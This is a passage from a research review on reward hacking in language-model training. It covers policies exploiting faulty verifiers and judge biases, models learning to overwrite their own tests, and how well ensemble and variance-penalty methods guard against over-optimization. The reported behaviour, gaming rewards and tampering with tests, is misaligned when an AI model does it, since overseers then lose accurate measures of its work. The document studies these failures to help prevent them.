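Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. That only slowed the "python" collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then gave every answer the same reward, so only the steps with the correct verifier provided a training signal.

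### A test suite with natural errors

Real verifiers contain accidental errors. MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these errors affect training, choosing the main analysis before seeing the data. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a newer set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter coding model and the 250 training tasks.

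The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two sets of models finished 0.2 points apart on held-out tasks, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training, and their share showed no upward trend, even when training was continued to 800 steps. Two other models gave similar results.

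These errors were persistent because the tests accept the same wrong program every time, so they should not average out as random flips do. But Zhang's evidence suggests that the models did not learn to exploit them during training. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit. Sixteen programs sampled per task before training predicted which tasks would leak reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

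A probable reason is that each gap in the tests is specific to one task. A program that wrongly passes the tests for sorting a list doesn't help with parsing a date, so the model has no general habit to learn, unlike with "python". Also, when correct and wrong programs in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones.

This result offers limited reassurance. Training improved the models by only 2 or 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain. The models were also small and the runs short. About half of the apparent false positives were correct programs that the newer tests wrongly rejected.

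### From verifiers to reward models

Lv and colleagues had reward models in mind, but a reward model's errors are not random, though some may behave as if they were. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated how often real reward models wrongly accept or reject mathematics answers, then corrected the updates as if those errors were random. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points from this correction, which would be hard to explain if random-looking errors played no part.

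But systematic errors in learned scorers have led to the same failures as planted triggers. When a policy was trained against the judge described in the previous section, which accepted empty solution openings, 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually reduced to "Thought Process:". Whether this happens depends partly on chance. In another study in the survey, a policy trained against a judge that answered yes or no collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly onto empty outputs. A third study planted eight biases in judges that graded answers against a list of criteria. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The biases least connected with the task took longest to exploit.

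The verifier experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because a verifier's score stops at 1. The "python" trigger could only tie with a correct answer, and learning stopped once every answer earned the reward. A reward model can score an exploit above every good answer, and the score may keep rising as the policy exaggerates the trait, so plateaus should be rarer and decline more common. But RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which Zhang's runs did not, and the penalty limits how far a trait can spread. The division of errors into random, avoidable and exploitable should therefore carry over to reward models, but the error rates and step counts should not.

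### Errors that training may never reach

The claim that optimization concentrates on the largest errors fits the ideal optimum better than it fits the path training takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses that path for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest case, where an update to one output does not affect any other, the logit of an output y (the number that sets its probability before normalization) grows at the rate

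π(y) · [U(y) − average U]

The push an output gets is its current probability multiplied by its advantage. If two outputs have the same advantage but one is 1,000 times rarer, the rarer one gets a push 1,000 times weaker. Exponential reweighting and best-of-n don't have this probability factor, which is why an exploit in one output out of 10,000 could take over so quickly in the earlier invented example.

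The paper proves that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs make almost no difference. Suppose two reward functions disagree only on outputs whose total initial probability is q. Policies trained on each of them up to time T stay within a distance ε of one another if

q ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest disagreement and B depends on how the policy represents outputs. The exponential makes this a weak guarantee for long training. With B = 1, each further unit of time requires q to be about 22,000 times smaller. The theorem also assumes exact updates and a simple policy. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so training can still reach an improbable exploit by the small steps described earlier.

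Training can't reinforce an exploit that the starting policy never produces. In Rad and colleagues' equation, any kind of answer with zero initial probability stays at zero, which limits the learning of wrong answers as well as correct ones. Earlier training on examples of an exploit can remove this protection. In work summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% showed a program overwriting its own tests. Two of the six began doing the same within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models still learned to overwrite the tests, but according to the survey their performance leveled off instead of collapsing. A Llama model did not adopt the exploit even after seeing the examples. Size alone may matter less than earlier exposure, since Gao and colleagues'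 larger policy did not over-optimize more than their smaller one.

### Errors that help

An error can even speed up learning. A simulation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses a task where the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts out giving the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. By the formula above, the mediocre output's logit at first grows about 89 times as fast as the best output's, so the mediocre output soon takes nearly all the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and training stalls because the best output has an advantage of only about 0.2 and almost no probability.

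If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy doesn't stall on it and moves straight toward the best output. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best output starts out rare enough. Conversely, a bad output that wrongly gets a middling score can stall training for a long time, even though the reward model still ranks the best output first.

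One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give answers that met two constraints, one of which might be to start with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other and the reward gave partial credit for meeting just one, the model often learned only the easy one. Giving no credit for partly correct answers let it learn both, although this could be called an error in how the reward scored those answers. In some cases, however, only partial credit worked.

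These ideas led to a modified measure of reward-model accuracy. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, because training will make those answers less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models, the modified measure usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with policy quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help. Knowing in principle which errors are harmless has so far been of limited use for choosing a reward model.

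### Whether an agent has to look for errors

The policy discussed so far does not reason about the scorer. Some worries about advanced AI concern an agent that searches through its possible plans for the one a grader would rate highest. Such an agent would deliberately seek out the grader's mistakes. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* that building a grader to withstand this is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", because developers need not build such agents.

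Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever their mother would rate as hard work with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, tricks that win the mother's approval become more attractive. The second child may misjudge what counts as hard work, but has no reason to look for ways to be fooled and will avoid any they foresee. Similarly, an agent that cares about making diamonds gains nothing from a plan that only makes it believe there are more diamonds. On this view, people's values are imperfect too, but someone who cares about their brother doesn't search through trillions of plans for one that exploits a flaw in their idea of his happiness.

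Turner's critics replied that the difficulty has only moved to how the agent gets its values. If training sometimes rewards pictures of diamonds by mistake, the agent may come to value pictures. It would then pursue them wholeheartedly, with no sense of exploiting anyone, and its developers would see the same result as if it had exploited a grader. The critics added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't find its mistakes. Considering just a few plans doesn't make an agent safe either, since much depends on where those plans come from. Another critic thought Turner's argument worked only against simple graders that never change.

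Turner answered that values can tolerate imperfections that a grader cannot, because nothing is searching for the values' weak points. That is plausible for small gaps in an otherwise sound value, such as failing to notice diamonds in some situations. It is less convincing for a value directed at the wrong thing, which is the case the critics had in mind. Both sides relied on thought experiments, so the dispute remains open.

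Turner was discussing how a trained agent makes decisions, and explicitly set aside what a grader does during training. The arithmetic models did not search for the verifier's mistakes either. They occasionally wrote "python", training reinforced it, and they lost the ability to add. Turner's argument doesn't rule out errors that a policy finds by accident, but it does apply to errors that only a deliberate search would find. If an agent isn't motivated to look for those errors and so never triggers them, training has nothing to reinforce.

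## What a variance penalty measures and what it misses

A developer who doesn't know which outputs a reward model overrates can still be cautious, by lowering the score of any output about which the reward model seems unsure. The usual way to do this is a variance penalty. Instead of the proxy reward alone, the developer maximizes

m(y) − k · s(y)

where m(y) is the estimated score of output y, s(y) is the standard deviation of that estimate, and k sets how cautious to be. Some versions subtract a multiple of the variance, s², instead.

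The penalty can change the ranking only if s differs between outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies such a penalty to best-of-n, states that the uncertainty must be small for typical outputs and large for atypical ones, so that the penalized score of an overrated output falls to its true value or below.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the main ways to obtain s. The most common is an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random parameters and sometimes train on different samples of the comparisons. For each response, m is the mean of their scores and s is the standard deviation, also called the ensemble disagreement. To save computation, many developers train several small scoring layers on top of one shared language model.

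A Bayesian method uses a single reward model but treats the weights of its final layer as uncertain. The model turns each output into a list of numbers z, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. A Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights, gives the score's uncertainty as s = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H measures how much the features differed within the training comparisons. The uncertainty is large for outputs that differ from others in ways the comparisons rarely covered.

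Ensemble disagreement can be large for reasons that don't matter. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, which gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be meaningless, because reward scores have no natural zero and one model's scores may all be higher than another's. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that pulls scores toward zero so that these offsets don't count as uncertainty.

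### When caution provably works

The main guarantee comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying out actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute much of the difficulty to what they call spurious correlation, a form of the optimizer's curse that arises because the same data determine both the estimation errors and the choice of policy.

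Suppose one option is worth 1 and the dataset contains 100 trials of it. Another 100 options are worth 0 and have one trial each. The noise in every trial has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 single-trial estimates averages 2.5, so choosing the option with the highest estimate almost always means choosing a worthless one.

Now subtract a penalty Γ(y) that is at least as large as the absolute error at every output. Let ŷ be the output with the highest penalized score and y* any output to compare it with. Then

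V(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ m(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ V(y*) − 2Γ(y*)

The first step holds because m overstates the true value by at most Γ, the second because ŷ has the highest penalized score, and the third because m understates the true value by at most Γ. If we average the bound over the outputs of a comparison policy, the true value of the chosen output falls short of that policy's average true value by at most 2E[Γ]. Jin and colleagues prove the general version for multi-step tasks, where the penalties add up across steps.

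In the invented example, a penalty of 4 divided by the square root of the number of trials has a 99.4% probability of bounding all 101 errors. It subtracts 0.4 points from the good option's score and 4 from each of the others. If those bounds hold, the option with the highest penalized score is at most 0.8 points worse than the good option, which rules out every worthless option.

Γ is averaged under the comparison policy, so the penalty needs to be small only for the good outputs the developer hopes to match. For outputs the data barely cover, the penalty can be very large and the reward model can be badly wrong. This is the protection a developer wants against exploits.

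Theorists have applied the argument to RLHF. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward, large enough that, with high probability, the result does not exceed the true reward for any output. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) concludes that pessimism is important for guaranteeing a good policy. But its bound relies on fixed features. The features of real reward models usually change during training, and the paper leaves open how to construct a bound for that case. The guarantee in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model could represent. Under such assumptions, the error comes from having too few comparisons, and statisticians know how to bound that kind of error.

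Banerjee and colleagues analyse an especially favourable case, in which errors are normally distributed around zero, independent across outputs and of known variance. They prove that accounting for the variances makes a policy less likely to end up worse than its starting point. In their simulation with three possible responses, where the worst response had the noisiest score, the chance of ending up worse fell from 39% to 0.15%.

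In practice, s is an estimate, and nobody has shown that k · s bounds the error at every output. *RewardUQ* found the uncertainty bounds of several methods well calibrated, with average errors below one percentage point in the predicted preference probabilities. But it measured calibration on pairs from a fixed benchmark and did not test policies optimized against the scores. Average calibration, like average accuracy, can be good even when the bound fails badly for one output in 10,000.

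### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose an ensemble has J reward models, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. We can split each error into a part shared by all the models, with variance ρσ², and an individual part that is independent between models, with variance (1 − ρ)σ².

Averaging the scores leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the individual parts by J. The error of the ensemble's mean therefore has variance

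ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Disagreement depends only on the individual parts, because the shared part moves every score by the same amount. The expected squared distance of the scores from their mean is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Afrin and Shihab derive both formulas. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the mean's error has a variance of 0.68σ², about the same as averaging 1.5 independent models would give. The expected disagreement is 0.32σ². A developer who assumed the models' errors were independent would multiply the disagreement by 5/4 to estimate each model's error variance, getting 0.4σ², and divide by five to get 0.08σ² for the mean. The actual variance of the mean's error, 0.68σ², is 8.5 times as large.

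Adding models makes the underestimate worse. With 100 models, the actual variance is still 0.60σ², but the estimate from their disagreement would be 0.004σ². Disagreement can also make the mean look less accurate than it is. If the errors of 100 models were independent, the models would disagree a lot even though their mean was very accurate.

Most variance penalties don't divide by J. They use the spread of the individual scores, which in the five-model case is about 0.63σ, while the mean's error has a standard deviation of 0.82σ. Raising k to make up the difference would increase the average deduction, but it wouldn't direct more of it to the outputs that all the models overrate, because in this setup the spread at a given output is unrelated to the shared error there.

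No calculation from the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models each give a flattering answer 5 points. If the answer is worth 5, they are all right, and if it is worth −3, they all overrate it by 8. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything computed from them is too, including the mean, the spread and the lowest score.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function h(y) to the true value of each output and subtracting it from every model's error. This changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. Requiring errors to average zero over the base policy's outputs doesn't help, because h can also average zero. Finding the shared error therefore takes either outside evidence about true value or an assumption about the form the error can have.

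Outside evidence has errors of its own. If a developer measures the models' errors against one rater whose judgements contain independent noise, that noise is added to every model's apparent error and looks exactly like shared error. With two raters, the developer can measure how the models' apparent errors against one rater vary together with those against the other. Afrin and Shihab show that this removes the noise, provided the two raters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the models' errors, which would not be the case if both raters liked flattery.

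### Confident agreement on the wrong function

Bayesian uncertainty has the same problem, as the earlier straight-line reward model shows. It was trained on answers with at most six examples, and it gave 14.25 points to a worthless answer with twenty.

Suppose people rate 700 training answers, with one point of noise in each rating. The standard deviation of the fitted line at twenty examples is then 0.32 points, so the error is 44 standard deviations. With 7,000 ratings, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 points and the error becomes 139 standard deviations. The extra data shrinks the penalty but leaves the error unchanged. Five such models trained on separate samples of 7,000 answers would agree to within a few tenths of a point.

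This behaviour is general. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the case where a statistical model cannot represent the true process. As data accumulate, Bayesian inference settles on the parameters that come closest to the truth. Its uncertainty describes how precisely it has located those parameters, not how far they are from the truth, and collecting more data generally doesn't help. The resulting intervals can also have the wrong width even for those parameters. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the share of intervals that contain the correct values can be arbitrarily far from the stated share.

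One remedy Jewson describes is to give the data less weight, which widens the uncertainty. In the straight-line example, a penalty of two standard deviations would cover the error only if the developer counted 7,000 ratings as one or two. The methods for choosing the weight are mostly designed to match how much estimates would vary across repeated samples. But repeated samples of answers with at most six examples would all produce nearly the same wrong line.

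Neural networks can represent far more than straight lines, but the problem remains. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region and is simple elsewhere. Regularization, which keeps networks from fitting noise, made the networks miss the true curve in the oscillating region. Their errors were similar, so they disagreed little there.

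Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the ordinary random error. Networks trained on one dataset from different random starting points show how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how much it depends on which data the developer collected. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The usual ensemble of ten captured only the variation due to training. Training each network on a resampled version of the data still gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove, but a penalty needs an upper bound on the error.

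### Standard deviations and extreme errors

Even a correct standard deviation doesn't determine how often extreme errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, 2.3% of them are more than two standard deviations above zero. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the share could be as high as 20%. The gap between the two cases grows when a threshold has to hold for many outputs. For a developer to be 95% sure that none of 1,000 independent outputs has an error above the threshold, it must be about 3.9 standard deviations for a bell curve but about 140 if the shape of the distribution is unknown.

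The deduction should therefore depend on the whole distribution of plausible true values, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. If r is the uncertain true value of an output, the cautious score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

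For a bell curve, this equals the variance penalty m − s²/(2β). It approaches the mean when β is very large, and the lowest plausible value, or the lowest score in the ensemble, when β is very small.

For other distributions, the variance penalty can be far too small. Suppose an output has a 99% chance of being worth 5 and a 1% chance of being worth −15. With β = 1, its score is 2.8 under the variance penalty but −10.4 under the full formula. If each member of an ensemble were an independent draw from this distribution, five members would all score the output 5 about 95% of the time, and the penalty would be zero. The variance penalty can also be too large. When most models score an output high and a few score it low, a strong penalty can push the result below the lowest individual score. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest using low quantiles instead.

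Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. The estimated standard deviation will be less than half the true value for about 9% of outputs, and less than a quarter for 0.7%. Among 1,000 outputs, about seven will fall in the latter group and receive far too small a penalty, and selecting for a high penalized score favours them.

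Search adds a further difficulty. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the ensemble's mean score overstates the true value of a best-of-n winner. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v, the average overstatement is at most

√(2v log n)

plus any constant that the ensemble adds to every output for that prompt. The average loss compared with the best of the n outputs is at most twice this expression. For the five models above, with σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 3.1 points. Using the variance suggested by disagreement would give only 1.1.

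The bound grows by only about 41% between a thousand samples and a million. But the variance of the errors isn't enough to establish v, because errors with the same variance can have much heavier tails. The bound also assumes that each new output's chance of being overrated stays at the probability given by the formula, whatever the search has already found. That is reasonable for independent samples from a fixed policy, but not when the search learns which traits raise the score.

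Suppose all outputs have the same true value and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. For 1,000 independent samples, the bound is 3.7 points. Now suppose the search draws 1,000 samples in ten rounds of 100. Each round starts from the previous winner, keeps its error and adds new variation with the same standard deviation. The best of 100 gains 2.5 points on average, so the final winner is overrated by about 25 points. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to adaptive search only if the errors remain calibrated given all earlier search results, and they note that this can fail when a policy is training against the ensemble.

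### Optimizing the penalized score

Subtracting a penalty creates a new score, and the policy then optimizes that score. It is a proxy like any other, and it overrates every output whose error is larger than its penalty. An invented example with three candidates shows the effect. The reward models disagree about one exploit and agree about the other:

| Candidate | Mean score | Standard deviation | True value | Penalized score, k = 1 | Penalized score, k = 2 |
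|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Disputed exploit | 5 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Agreed exploit | 5 | 0.2 | −3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

With k = 1, both exploits score higher than the honest answer. Raising k to 2 eliminates the disputed exploit's lead but increases the agreed exploit's lead from 3.3 points to 3.6. The reward models disagree slightly more about the honest answer than about the agreed exploit, so a larger penalty lowers the honest answer's score more. Exponential reweighting with λ = 1 then multiplies the agreed exploit's probability relative to the honest answer's by about 37 at k = 2, compared with 20 without the penalty.

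No value of k reverses this order. At k = 40, the penalty becomes large enough to cover the agreed exploit's error of 8 points, so the condition for the guarantee holds for all three candidates. But the honest answer then scores −18 and the agreed exploit −3, so the exploit still wins. The guarantee only limits the loss to 40 points, twice the honest answer's penalty, so the actual loss of 5 doesn't violate it. A valid bound on the error is therefore useful only if it is also small for good outputs.

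A variance penalty can also discard good answers that are unusual. Suppose an unusual answer has a mean score and true value of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Its penalized score beats the honest answer's by 2 to 1.5 at k = 1, but loses by 0 to 1 at k = 2.

Developers sometimes use far weaker penalties. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that arranges products, videos and livestreams for users of a shopping service. The system's training reward is the mean of several reward models' scores minus 0.01 times their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 3 points lowers an output's reward by only 0.03. The paper calls this a conservative heuristic without a coverage guarantee and acknowledges that it doesn't correct bias shared by all the models.

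How much a penalty helps depends on how common each kind of exploit is. Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs are disputed exploits, 0.01% are agreed exploits and the rest are honest answers. Best-of-100 without a penalty selects an exploit 64% of the time. With the penalty (k = 2), it does so 1% of the time. But best-of-10,000 selects an agreed exploit 63% of the time even with the penalty.

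## How ensembles and uncertainty penalties have performed

In practice, the benefit of a variance penalty depends on how much of their error the reward models in an ensemble share, and on whether optimization reaches that shared error. Experiments since 2022 mostly show that ensembles help but don't prevent every exploit.

### Early results

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks error. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model, using the dataset of human summary comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. The members differed in the random starting values of their final layer and in which comparisons they trained on. To measure error exactly, Gleave and Irving first trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, then treated its predicted probabilities as correct and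 drew the ensemble's training labels from them.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Disagreement also didn't help in choosing which comparisons to label, since a reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons that the ensemble disagreed about was no more accurate than one trained on 4,096 random ones. The ensemble's overall predictions were still well calibrated, so a calibration check would not have revealed that its variance was a poor guide to its error.

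Earlier work had found a similar method useful in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks tested. Gleave and Irving suspected that pretraining explained why their results differed. Fine-tuning needs little data because each ensemble member stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving studied only summarization, and they never optimized a policy against the ensemble.

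Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did optimize policies, with much more favourable results. They copied the design of the 2022 scaling experiments, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies that trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. In some runs the team flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They tried three rules for combining the five scores:

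- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they called worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which they called uncertainty-weighted optimization.

In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were ranked by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were ranked by its lowest reward or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

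The decline in gold score was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules only reduced it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the decline without noticeably hurting performance. With a single proxy, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The design probably made the ensembles look more effective than they are. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular trait, whereas human annotators often favour the same traits. Any error that the gold model shared with all five proxies would also have gone undetected.

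### Twenty-five reward models per task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. Most ensembles start from one pretrained model because pretraining is expensive. The Google team instead pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used real human comparisons. In the third, the policy summarized news articles and the reward model judged whether each summary was faithful to its article.

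The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes. But two reward models from different pretrained copies chose different responses in best-of-16 selection more than half the time, on both the Reddit and assistant tasks.

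The team also had the other reward models score each winner. Those built from the same pretrained copy as the model that picked the winner scored it higher than those built from other copies. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share some of the errors that selection exploits. The two reward models in the Anthropic test described earlier were trained on separate halves of the data but had the same pretraining, so the gap between their scores for the same policy may understate the over-optimization.

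Five-member ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. On the Reddit task, a larger T5 reward model compared the summaries each method selected with the base policy's. Summaries selected by the mean score of the separately pretrained ensemble won 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model.

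In reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalty strengths. Weakening the penalty often lowered the scores that the larger model gave to policies trained against a single reward model or a fine-tuning ensemble. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only when the members were of the smallest size. Scores from a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more of these declines. The larger model had been trained on the same data as the ensembles and probably shared some of their errors.

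Cautious rules for combining the scores improved little on the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean helped slightly, but only with the smaller models on the Reddit task. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues.

The team then examined how the policies' outputs had changed during reinforcement learning against the mean of a pretraining ensemble. They found five exploits that the ensemble had not prevented:

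- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, but about half of the trained policy's answers did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage they shared with the original post, allowing for gaps, also doubled.
- News summaries became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

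Policies trained against the individual members mostly drifted in the same directions, although only three of the five produced lists as often as the policy trained against the ensemble. The annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. Lists are more troubling, because they were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, yet several reward models with different pretraining extrapolated to a preference for them.

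These runs used the mean, so they don't directly show what a variance penalty would have done. A penalty might have slowed the spread of lists, since the members differed somewhat on them. It would have had much less effect on summary length, since all the members pushed length in the same direction.

### Judges from different families

Developers can try to make an ensemble more diverse by combining reward models built on different companies' language models. Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and treated a fifth, from the Llama family, as ground truth. For each of 200 prompts, the four models selected among 32 answers written by one of two small language models. Measured against the Llama reward model, their average score was only as accurate as the average of about 1.5 reward models with independent errors.

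Compared with using a single DeBERTa judge, averaging four judges reduced the overestimate of the winning answer's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. It reduced the quality gap between the winning answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%. The ensemble therefore improved the estimate of the winning answer's quality more than it improved the choice of answer.

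The true figure could be higher than 1.5 because the Llama judge's own mistakes look like errors that the other four judges share. It could also be lower if all five judges have the same blind spots. In a separate check, two candidate standards from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the choice of standard could therefore reverse a result.

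A second audit avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five judges on 120 problems, with 32 answers to each from a model of 360 million parameters. The model was so weak that only about 3% of its answers were correct, and just 44 of the problems had a correct answer to find. Averaging all five judges raised the share of problems with a correct selection by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The rules for using the judges' scores performed as follows:

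| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Statistical model of the judges' shared biases | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 13 |

No rule differed reliably from the mean. The last three beat it by one problem, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from 1.7 points worse to 4.2 points better. The audit is too small to rule out a useful advantage for the penalty, but it provides no evidence of one.

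Larger studies have also found that models with different names and developers can still make many of the same errors. According to Afrin and Shihab, Kohli found that nine leading judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found substantial dependence between their errors. Mixing developers and architectures did not reliably remove it. Both studies measured errors on fixed sets of items, without optimizing against the models.

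Low correlation between pairs of judges is not enough either. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Chen that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and no pair's errors are correlated. If the third judge is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together 25% of the time. If it is wrong only when exactly one of the first two is wrong, all three are never wrong together. The two panels have identical pairwise correlations, but only the first has shared errors among all three judges that optimization can exploit.

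### Training policies with uncertainty

The most favourable recent results come from methods that build uncertainty into training. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each output by the variance of its scores across several reward models. This keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour where the scores differ widely and lets it move more freely where they are similar. In one test, ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each scored the outputs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the score from a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters was treated as the true value. The team trained 80 policies with each penalty. The share that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29% with the ordinary penalty and 5% with the new one, while the average true value was statistically the same.

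Further tests repeated the comparison with two newer language models and three large models as judges. Each judge gave a range of plausible scores for an answer. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true value. The share of policies that ended up worse fell in all six combinations, with the largest drop from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 29% to 24%. These tests could not reveal a failure caused by shared error, because the error was random by construction and the method was given its exact variance. Only the GPT-2 test involved the reward models' own errors.

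The two penalties also differed in overall strength. In the algorithm as the paper describes it, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1, while the new penalty has a weight of 33 when a judge's range is 20 points wide. Some of the added reliability may therefore come from policies moving less overall rather than from caution about particular outputs.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into parts and trains one policy on each. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns to it, after adjusting for differences in scale. An answer that only one policy has learned to favour therefore stays rare.

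PEPO has been tested on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, much larger than those in the early ensemble studies. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off if there were enough policies. The 7-billion-parameter models needed two, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed three. Adding more made the smaller models worse because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1% with the Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods.

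Training the policies on separate data makes their chance errors differ, and these results suggest that such errors cause much of DPO's decline. The accompanying proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and it does not address systematic bias in the labels, because it defines true reward as whatever generated them. If every annotator likes flattery, flattery is part of the true reward under this definition, so the guarantee does not protect against it.

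### A claim that caution backfires

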